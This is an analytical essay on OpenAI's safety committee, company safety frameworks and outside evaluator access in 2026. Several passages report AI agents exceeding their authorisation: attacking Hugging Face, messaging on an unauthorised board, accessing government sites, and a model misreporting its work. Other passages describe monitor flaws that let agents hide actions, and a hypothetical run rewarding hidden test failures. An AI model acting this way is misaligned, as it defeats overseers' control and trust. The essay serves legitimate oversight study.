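OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has delayed models, a much smaller step than firing a chief executive. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", as Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom. The *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quotes more of the transcript, in which Kolter said the committee had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

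Kolter's testimony is probably the best public evidence that a board committee can delay a frontier model. People who want boards to be responsible for safety need a committee that can say no to executives who are determined to release a model. People who expect investors to win doubt that any committee will do so when billions of dollars are at stake. The testimony doesn't settle the disagreement, because OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether management objected. If the executives were happy to wait, the two delays are weak evidence of what would happen if they weren't.

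### What the committee may halt

OpenAI described its release process in its *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025). It works roughly as follows:

1. A group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and safeguards, and makes a recommendation.
2. OpenAI's leadership considers the recommendation.
3. The committee oversees major releases and can delay one until the company has dealt with its safety concerns.

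The nonprofit's board gave the committee its powers in a resolution passed in September 2024. On 27 October 2025 they also became part of a signed agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. The agreement lets the committee require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. For example, if tests put a model just below the level at which OpenAI requires extra protection against hacking, the committee could still hold the model back because it doesn't trust the tests.

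The company and the Foundation also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that the deal was meant to give the committee a "pretty active role".

The agreement is less clear about models still in training, because the explicit power to halt covers releases. The committee can probably also stop a training run or a dangerous test, since the approval right refers back to the 2024 resolution, which covers safety practices in "model development and deployment". OpenAI has not published the contract, which would show how far this power extends, or explained what it counts as a safety and security matter.

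The uncertainty matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any release. Not For Private Gain uses OpenAI's own reports to show that staff made the decisions leading up to the attack. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later, and the attack began four days after that. The public does not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings.

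### What it can find out and who can overrule it

The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He receives the information the company regularly gives its directors, and anything else it gives them about AI safety. This access doesn't help much if executives haven't told the directors about a problem.

Another clause that may be more useful requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, whatever staff time, research and access to models it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could use this clause to demand test results or an interview with an engineer, though it might need the full board's support.

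The agreement gives no one, including the company's executives, the right to overrule the committee. When the company's directors deal with safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A director therefore can't argue against a delay because it would cost $2 billion, but could still argue that it would let a less careful rival take the lead, since a director might honestly believe that this would be worse for humanity.

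The Foundation's board is in a stronger position because it created the committee, so it can presumably change the committee's powers or replace its members. Under the agreement, the Foundation must warn the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but it doesn't need his consent. OpenAI must also send him a copy of the approval contract and any material amendments, but the agreement doesn't prohibit ending that contract. By contrast, the separate contract on staff and resources can end only with the Foundation's written consent.

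The attorney general can take a dispute over the agreement to court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. This is a real restraint on the Foundation's board, but it may be too slow to stop a model due for release within a week.

### Who sits on the committee

OpenAI's safety committee had four members in November 2025, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* All but Kolter also sat on the company's board. When OpenAI announced the committee's new membership in September 2024, the other three members were the retired general Paul Nakasone, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Adam D'Angelo, who had kept his board seat through the 2023 crisis. Altman left the committee in 2024, which observers saw as a way to make it more independent.

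Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the Foundation's board and the committee on 9 September 2026. Like Kolter, he is a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. His appointment met a condition that both attorneys general had set. The version in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year, and Christiano joined about six weeks before that deadline.

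Christiano is not an obvious choice for a company that wants a compliant director. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices in particular. He was also encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members took the problem. He advises the US government on technology, which could create a conflict of interest if the government has a stake in a decision about a model. In his statement, he doesn't mention any decisions from which he would step aside for that reason.

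The Foundation now has 11 directors, and all but Kolter and Christiano also sit on the company's board. If the committee's other members have stayed the same, it has five members, and Kolter and Christiano would lose a vote if the other three opposed them. Most of the people who could change the committee's powers are also company directors.

Under the rules, this overlap matters less than it seems to, because directors must put the mission first on safety questions whichever board they are sitting on. They must also attend annual training on their duties to each board. The overlap may matter more in practice, because a director who helped plan a launch as a member of the company's board would find it awkward to block it as a member of the committee. But directors who know the company well may be better at spotting a problem that its executives would prefer not to discuss.

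Time is another constraint, because the members all work part-time. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may mean less than it seems to. Still, the description fits poorly with the power of the Foundation's committee to stop a release.

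### The critics' report card

The *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy document that critics of OpenAI published for the agreement's first anniversary, grades the company on its promises. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", and treats Christiano's appointment as public relations. It also points out that D'Angelo, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, which the critics call part of a pattern of self-dealing. This is relevant to the committee if D'Angelo is still a member, though a stake in a chip supplier is only indirectly related to a decision about a model's safety.

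Some of the document's claims go too far. It says the agreement requires the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly, but the clause requires the company to provide resources that the Foundation reasonably needs. It also criticises OpenAI for removing a reference to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. But Not For Private Gain, which is critical of the company, rates OpenAI as having kept its promise not to change the mission in its legal charter.

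OpenAI does not appear to have answered the document publicly. The nearest thing to a reply is Kolter's testimony from months earlier. The critics complain that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years. Kolter told the court that about 200 people worked on safety and that other teams had taken over some of the research of two of the dissolved teams, according to Lopatto and Field. He also listed the Preparedness team, which assesses severe risks, among those still working. The critics say OpenAI dissolved that team too, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face.

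### What the companies' frameworks commit them to

A committee can refuse a release more easily if the company has already written down when it will stop and who decides. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) checked how far companies had done this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score, they gave supporting quotations, their reasons and suggestions for improvement.

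Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards alone don't explain the low scores.

Board oversight falls under the study's section on risk governance, along with decision-making, internal challenge, audit, risk culture and transparency. The median score for this section was 20%, but a company that copied the best practices would have scored 75%. This was the largest gap in the study, perhaps because a company can adopt a bank's system of committees and auditors, whereas there is no settled method yet for measuring the risk that an AI system escapes control.

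The detailed scores were poor on the arrangements that would help a board most:

- **A senior executive responsible for risk.** The median was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for describing such a post in detail, and three other companies scored 25% each.
- **Internal audit.** Seven of the 12 companies scored 0%.
- **Final decisions.** Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who had the last word or a veto.

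The study grades documents, but a company can follow good practices it never wrote down or ignore the ones it did. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by a group that included Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, so a critic could fairly object that the study partly measures agreement with his approach. Even so, a framework that doesn't name the person who decides is a weak basis for holding anyone responsible.

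Several of the frameworks have changed since the 2025 scores. Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, found in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause. The 2025 scores may therefore be too high for some of the current versions.

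OpenAI has two frameworks. Its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, sets out its own approach to severe risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is meant to satisfy California and European Union law. Under the newer document, the legal department manages updates, and the company presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight". The section is headed "Update and approval process" but doesn't identify who approves them. The document also doesn't mention the committee's power to halt a release. For more detail on release decisions, it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, which predates the restructuring and, according to Not For Private Gain, doesn't mention that power either.

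In August, OpenAI promised to rewrite its Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Adding a short paragraph to it on the committee's power and who can override it would fix the omission.

### Who made OpenAI's decisions in 2026

Between early August and late September 2026, OpenAI slowed or paused work on its best models several times, and released the most capable of them in between. The table lists who announced each decision and, separately, the committee's known part in it. The person who announced a decision may not have made it, so the middle column is only a clue to who did.

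| Decision | Who announced or explained it | The committee's known part |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the development of GPT-6 Astra, 7 August | The company | None known |
| Pause some training for two weeks, announced 18 August | The company and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki | Briefings on new controls after the Hugging Face incident |
| Restart the largest training run, 28 August | The company | None known |
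| Begin releasing GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | The company | It oversees major releases, but no verdict is public |
| Pause training of the most advanced models, late September | The company | None known |
| Hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | None known |

OpenAI slowed Astra's development because of its hacking abilities, and said the Preparedness Framework required this. A White House official told reporters that the company had voluntarily informed the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The public does not know whether the committee approved the decision or even discussed it.

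On 18 August, OpenAI announced a pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models it planned to release. It said it wanted time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, and it identified the decision-maker only as "we". In its earlier notice, *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, OpenAI wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on strict new controls that were slowing its research. A briefing gives directors a chance to object, but they may only have listened.

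OpenAI also introduced a new rule that relies on employees to stop training. Automated monitors should alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Relying on employees makes sense because part-time directors can't respond to alarms at all hours. The committee should instead check that staff follow the rule when a pause is expensive.

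OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company held back larger training runs for more than two weeks while it set higher standards for them. It restarted the biggest on 28 August and began releasing Astra six days later. By then it had placed Astra at the Critical level for hacking, the highest in the Preparedness Framework. But the framework listed no safeguards for a Critical model, because OpenAI had planned to update it before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain complains that the company was improvising the safeguards.

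Details of the decision to release Astra would therefore be the most revealing. The committee's power to halt a release regardless of the thresholds mattered more than usual, because there was no published standard for a Critical model. The committee may have examined the safeguards closely and found them good, or demanded changes before it agreed. It may also have had little choice once the launch was under way. Christiano can't have influenced the decision as a member, since he joined six days after the release began.

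The late September pause followed OpenAI's disclosure that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization. The company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*), but it did not say who would make that judgment.

OpenAI gave its fullest explanation for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its researchers had raised concerns, and Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain as saying that the new version was less likely than earlier ones to give up when a task became difficult, but didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised or report clearly on the work it had done. Neither news report mentions the committee.

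These episodes show that OpenAI's managers sometimes restrain themselves, and a company deserves some credit for holding back a nearly finished product. The episodes don't show what happens when managers want to release a model and the committee objects. The committee may be largely irrelevant, and management may have made all the decisions. Or executives may hold back weak models because they expect the committee to ask hard questions. Kolter's remark that requests for data had delayed several models fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

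### The other four companies

The public knows even less about the other companies. None of their directors is known to have testified, as Kolter did, that a committee delayed a model.

Anthropic is not known to have given its board's safety and risk committee a contractual approval right like the one at OpenAI. The full board can stop a release, and the directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust could outvote the rest on an ordinary decision. It is not publicly known whether those directors have ever used their majority to change a decision about a model.

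Anthropic has the strongest written arrangements of the five. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks it first overall and in governance, partly for its relatively strong transparency and established framework. But its overall grade was a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh with a failing grade. The grades help compare what companies disclose, but they can't show whether a board has ever refused its management, since a board could refuse in private and get no credit.

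Alphabet's directors have to think about advertising and cloud computing as well as AI safety, and SpaceX's directors have to think about rockets. More committees may be available to compare after 31 January 2027, the target date for the board committees promised in the White House Accord. A new committee at Meta or SpaceX would still face a founder who can replace the directors, and no attorney general has negotiated powers for such a committee.

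### Records that would show a refusal

Suppose that on 1 June OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends releasing a model, and executives schedule the launch for 10 June. On 5 June the committee demands a stronger safeguard, and the model comes out on 26 June. The recommendation, the original launch plan and the committee's resolution would together prove that the committee had refused management's plan. If OpenAI disclosed only the final approval, the committee would appear to have agreed to everything.

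Informal influence is harder to trace. If Kolter asks for more data and the launch slips by two weeks, there may be no written refusal. A log of the committee's requests, with the date of each answer and any change to the schedule, would capture this. Records of votes and recusals would show whether members who also sit on the company's board vote differently from Kolter and Christiano.

The Not For Private Gain coalition has asked OpenAI to explain when the committee required safeguards or halted a release, and how the committee learned of incidents. It has also asked to see the 2024 resolution and the contract's definition of safety and security. OpenAI's agreement with California requires it to publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and the coalition wants these details in the first report, which fell due around late October 2026. The agreement doesn't explicitly require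 the report to cover the committee.

Outsiders have few ways to obtain the committee's minutes. Shareholders can inspect some of the company's records, but probably not these minutes, because the committee belongs to the Foundation, which has no shareholders. California's attorney general is better placed. Under his agreement, senior company staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of another Foundation committee twice a year. He could ask for the minutes at any of these meetings, though he would not have to publish them.

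Kolter had declined before the trial to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential, according to an interview carried by The Independent. The public learned about the two formal delays only because he had to answer questions under oath. OpenAI has good reasons to keep some details secret, especially if a model has a weakness that hackers could use. But it could publish the dates of the two requests, the length of each delay and whether management had wanted to go ahead, without describing the weakness.

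## Whether evaluators can be independent on the company's terms

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, begins a six-week safety assessment inside OpenAI in early December 2026. Transluce will report its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but OpenAI can ask for cuts to the public version, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

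Anthropic and OpenAI announced seven arrangements with outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026. In all seven, the company chose the evaluator and decided how much to show it, so the evaluator's independence depends heavily on the terms.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic has gone furthest with METR. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report.

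Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR also works with its competitors, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share details when a question depends on them. METR also bars its researchers on other Anthropic projects from seeing the embedded team's work. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*).

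METR doesn't need approval to publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can complain publicly about a redaction without revealing what was removed.

Anthropic plans to offer evaluators three levels of access:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
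2. In the second tier they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
3. The third tier, which METR has, adds employee-like access to similar publication rights.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could legally stop it from publishing the review. SecureBio did publish a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review.

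The arrangement with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is also at an early stage. Faculty's work would include testing models, attacking them to find weaknesses and checking whether they behave as intended. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in Anthropic and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has a business partnership with Anthropic, so Faculty is an awkward choice by that standard, even if its staff are scrupulous.

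METR probably got better terms partly because it could bargain. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. METR had published a proposal the day before, asking developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication. A less well-known evaluator would find it harder to hold out for such terms.

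### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It offered them "deep access" to the resources they need, which can include source code, training data and conversations with its researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests missed. Transluce will examine how good OpenAI's alignment tests are. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems.

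The table compares the four arrangements with the most detailed terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team size | Six | Six | Not announced | Not announced |
| Duration | Not announced | Four months | Six weeks | Not announced |
| Systems open to the team | About what Anthropic's own risk teams see, with the exceptions above | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with their raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run |
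| Freedom to speak with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Employees whom OpenAI has approved | Researchers who can provide context | None mentioned in the announcement |
| Access to internal messages | Not spelled out, though the team can use internal tools | No | No | No |
| Who may block publication | Nobody, for findings on risks, incidents and practices | OpenAI, for some information that comes from staff | OpenAI, for all results on internal-only models | Not announced |
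| Redaction rights | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can object publicly | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Not announced |
| Payment and possible conflicts | No payment; free use of models | Earlier joint research with OpenAI | No payment; OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and desks | No payment; free use of models |

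Transluce's terms are the easiest to judge because it published them at length. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the work and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. The right to go to the committee is unusual because it lets an evaluator complain to people the chief executive doesn't manage.

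The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. It could cover a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back in September. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed a danger in such a model, the committee would hear about it but the public would not.

Goodfire is closer to a contractor than an auditor. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the "primary audience" for the work, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may improve safety a good deal, but a company is poorly placed to audit a client that recently considered buying it.

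### What Apollo can do with an employee's remark

Apollo's agreement has a special rule for information that comes from conversations with OpenAI's staff. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a training run last spring gave agents higher scores for hiding failed tests, and that a manager knew about it. The remark would pass through these steps:

1. **OpenAI controls who takes part in the conversation.** Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If an engineer who is not on the list approaches Apollo, the researcher must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance.
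2. **Apollo looks for other evidence.** It has access to reinforcement learning results, including the rewards and the available reasoning of the models. If these show that the run rewarded concealment, Apollo has established the finding independently and doesn't need OpenAI to confirm it.
3. **If Apollo can't find such evidence, it asks for an attestation.** This is a formal statement by OpenAI that the information is correct.
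4. **OpenAI agrees or declines.** If it agrees, Apollo can publish the information. If it declines, Apollo must leave the information out, but can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report's conclusions.
5. **OpenAI can request redactions.** It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect their ability to judge its work.

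The scores the engineer mentioned should appear in the training records, so Apollo could probably publish that part of the remark without help. Evidence of what the manager knew is more likely to be in internal messages, which Apollo can't read, so it would probably have to ask OpenAI to confirm an accusation against one of OpenAI's own managers.

A decent reason for the rule is that employees can misremember things or know only part of the story, and a false accusation in an official report would be hard to undo. Journalists also look for a second source before they print such a claim, but they can use another employee as that source. Apollo's rule appears to treat the second employee's account as one more conversation that needs an attestation.

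The rule could also expose the engineer. To request an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed, and perhaps only five people knew about the training run. California's frontier safety law would not protect an employee who had told only an outside evaluator, so some engineers will reasonably decide to keep quiet.

### Altman's pledge of employee-like access

Critics think the November agreements fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She said employees are important because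 they point out what evaluators are missing.

Transluce agrees about the level of access, at least for its own pilot, and says in its announcement that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called METR's scope "extremely narrow", though he thought the agreements were reasonable as a first step. Mowshowitz objects that none of the four assessments covers the main job of an embedded evaluator, which is to check whether the company follows its own safety rules.

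OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. They can also use the attestation process to ask OpenAI for statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who runs the programme, said that the assessors were getting some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use.

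Her description is probably accurate, since few outsiders have ever examined the training records of a company's largest run. METR can also set its own priorities within that run. But even with access to sensitive material, OpenAI's assessors can't explore an unfamiliar part of the company's work and ask a stranger about it the way an employee can.

As of November, OpenAI had therefore not kept Altman's promise, though it may still do so. Transluce expects to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access, including information on how test results affect decisions to release models. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to a wider METR assessment of its monitoring systems. But OpenAI's announcement linked the November agreements to the White House Accord and, as Mowshowitz noticed, didn't mention Altman's pledge. The accord is much easier to satisfy than the pledge because it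 calls for only an independent assessment of the company's controls.

### The Hugging Face investigation and the monitoring exercise

Outside access had produced results before these agreements. METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI first linked the attack to its own agents. The agents should have been isolated from each other, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised.

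OpenAI let METR publish these findings, although they were embarrassing for the company. But METR's title describes the investigation as "brief" and limits it to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, so it was not an inquiry into OpenAI's managers. The public knows about the warnings that staff received on 27 June and 4 July mainly from OpenAI's own reports.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, carried out their attack on OpenAI's monitoring system at almost the same time, from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site, and their company devices never left the premises. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff.

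One weakness METR and Redwood found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents bypass security restrictions and act with all their users' permissions. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes when they published their summary in October.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently reveal that it had done so. Readers of the summary therefore could not tell whether something important was missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

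### METR's report on Anthropic's pace

METR's November report on Anthropic shows how much an evaluator can learn from deep access and how little of the evidence may reach the public. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because if AI systems help build better AI systems, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone is prepared for them.

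Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of the evidence it used to assess Anthropic. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, staff surveys, internal documents and about 15 interviews with important employees. The interviews covered a wide range of subjects agreed in advance but left out especially sensitive topics. Anthropic refused to hand over relevant information in a few cases. Two Anthropic researchers also collected data and did some of the analysis, so METR depended partly on people who worked for the company it was assessing.

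The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

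METR is confident that a faster increase in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI would account for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Most of AI's contribution came from researchers using it as an assistant, and METR saw only early signs of AI making important contributions by itself.

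Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that, in informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them, and because a programmer who writes code much faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

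METR may have overestimated the acceleration, because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration if AI is now taking over more research tasks. It found no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as new information arrived, and it doesn't have much confidence in this conclusion.

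Access to unreleased models made little difference to the headline figure. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was 1.9 because it included newer internal models, but the gap is well within the margin of error. METR contributed more by investigating the causes and by giving outsiders a reason to believe a number that had previously come only from the company.

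METR made a more pointed criticism in a companion review published the same day. After reading both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, it concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Dario Amodei had acknowledged this kind of omission in September. Outsiders could not have found the discrepancy without access to the private version.

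### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible obstacles to faster progress.

The contract let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and say whether its findings depended on that material. In its text, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR promises a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than they should. Researchers at both organisations were also very unsure how to fit the evidence together, so a reader who saw all of it might well reach a different conclusion.

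Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement defending them. He wrote that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse.

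This is a good argument, because people who worry about rapid AI progress should not want a guide to it published online. But the same details are also Anthropic's most valuable trade secrets, so outsiders can't tell which motive led to a particular cut. Somebody with a duty of confidentiality could be shown the full report instead. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress demand the report, by subpoena if necessary.

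McCandlish also stressed that this project began well before the embedded evaluators arrived and is separate from them. METR therefore worked under three different sets of redaction rules in 2026:

| Project | What the company could redact | What METR could say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring exercise at OpenAI, July to August | Sensitive information | Nothing independently |
| Acceleration report at Anthropic, August to October | Any non-public information | That redactions took place, and whether findings depended on them |
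| Embedded team at Anthropic, announced in October | Narrow categories fixed in advance | That METR considers a redaction unjustified |

The written terms improved each time, but the embedded team's first report will show how narrow the categories are in practice. If Anthropic can still remove most of the important evidence, the new contract will have changed little beyond giving METR the right to object.

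### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Between Altman's pledge and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. All three had worked with people outside the company on safety, or on the methods outsiders would use to check it. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, where Korbak was METR's main contact. Wang had helped lead the work on safety cases, some of which Transluce will now read.

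About a week later they wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another internal council. Korbak and colleagues denied leaking a story to The Information about new kinds of AI model whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They pointed out that the story had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree limits on such models. They also gave separate accounts of what each of them had done:

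- Korbak said he had tried to follow OpenAI's policies as they then stood. The Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, and the company was writing the rules while it was under way.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning monitorable. He said he had coordinated with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
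- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, with permission. She said she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

The three also mentioned a rumour about a board-level memo that somebody had shared. They said OpenAI had never raised it with them, so they had no chance to respond.

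Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company can have good grounds to dismiss an employee who shares secrets, even if the employee means well and shares them with a safety group. The letter gives only one side, and OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without disclosing more confidential information. But if the rules on working with outside investigators were still being written, it matters which version applied when Korbak spoke to METR. The committee is in a good position to find out, since it could ask for the policies and messages from those weeks.

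The dismissals may affect outside evaluation whichever side is right. Engineers who have just seen METR's main contact lose his job will be more careful about what they tell assessors, even those on the approved list. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Clear rules would also help the company, because staff who understand them are less likely to break them.

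The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving auditors much less access, and they urged it to keep Altman's promise. After the November announcement, all three said publicly that OpenAI had retreated from that promise and that the terms made it easy to hide things. Balesni recalled that outside auditors were bargaining for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He said he had asked colleagues why there was anything to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. The terms that Apollo and Transluce published support much of what the three say about access.

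### Evidence that would show independence

The clearest test would be a case where an evaluator published a finding that the company had tried to stop. No such case is publicly known at either company. METR has published adverse findings, but Anthropic seems to have accepted them.

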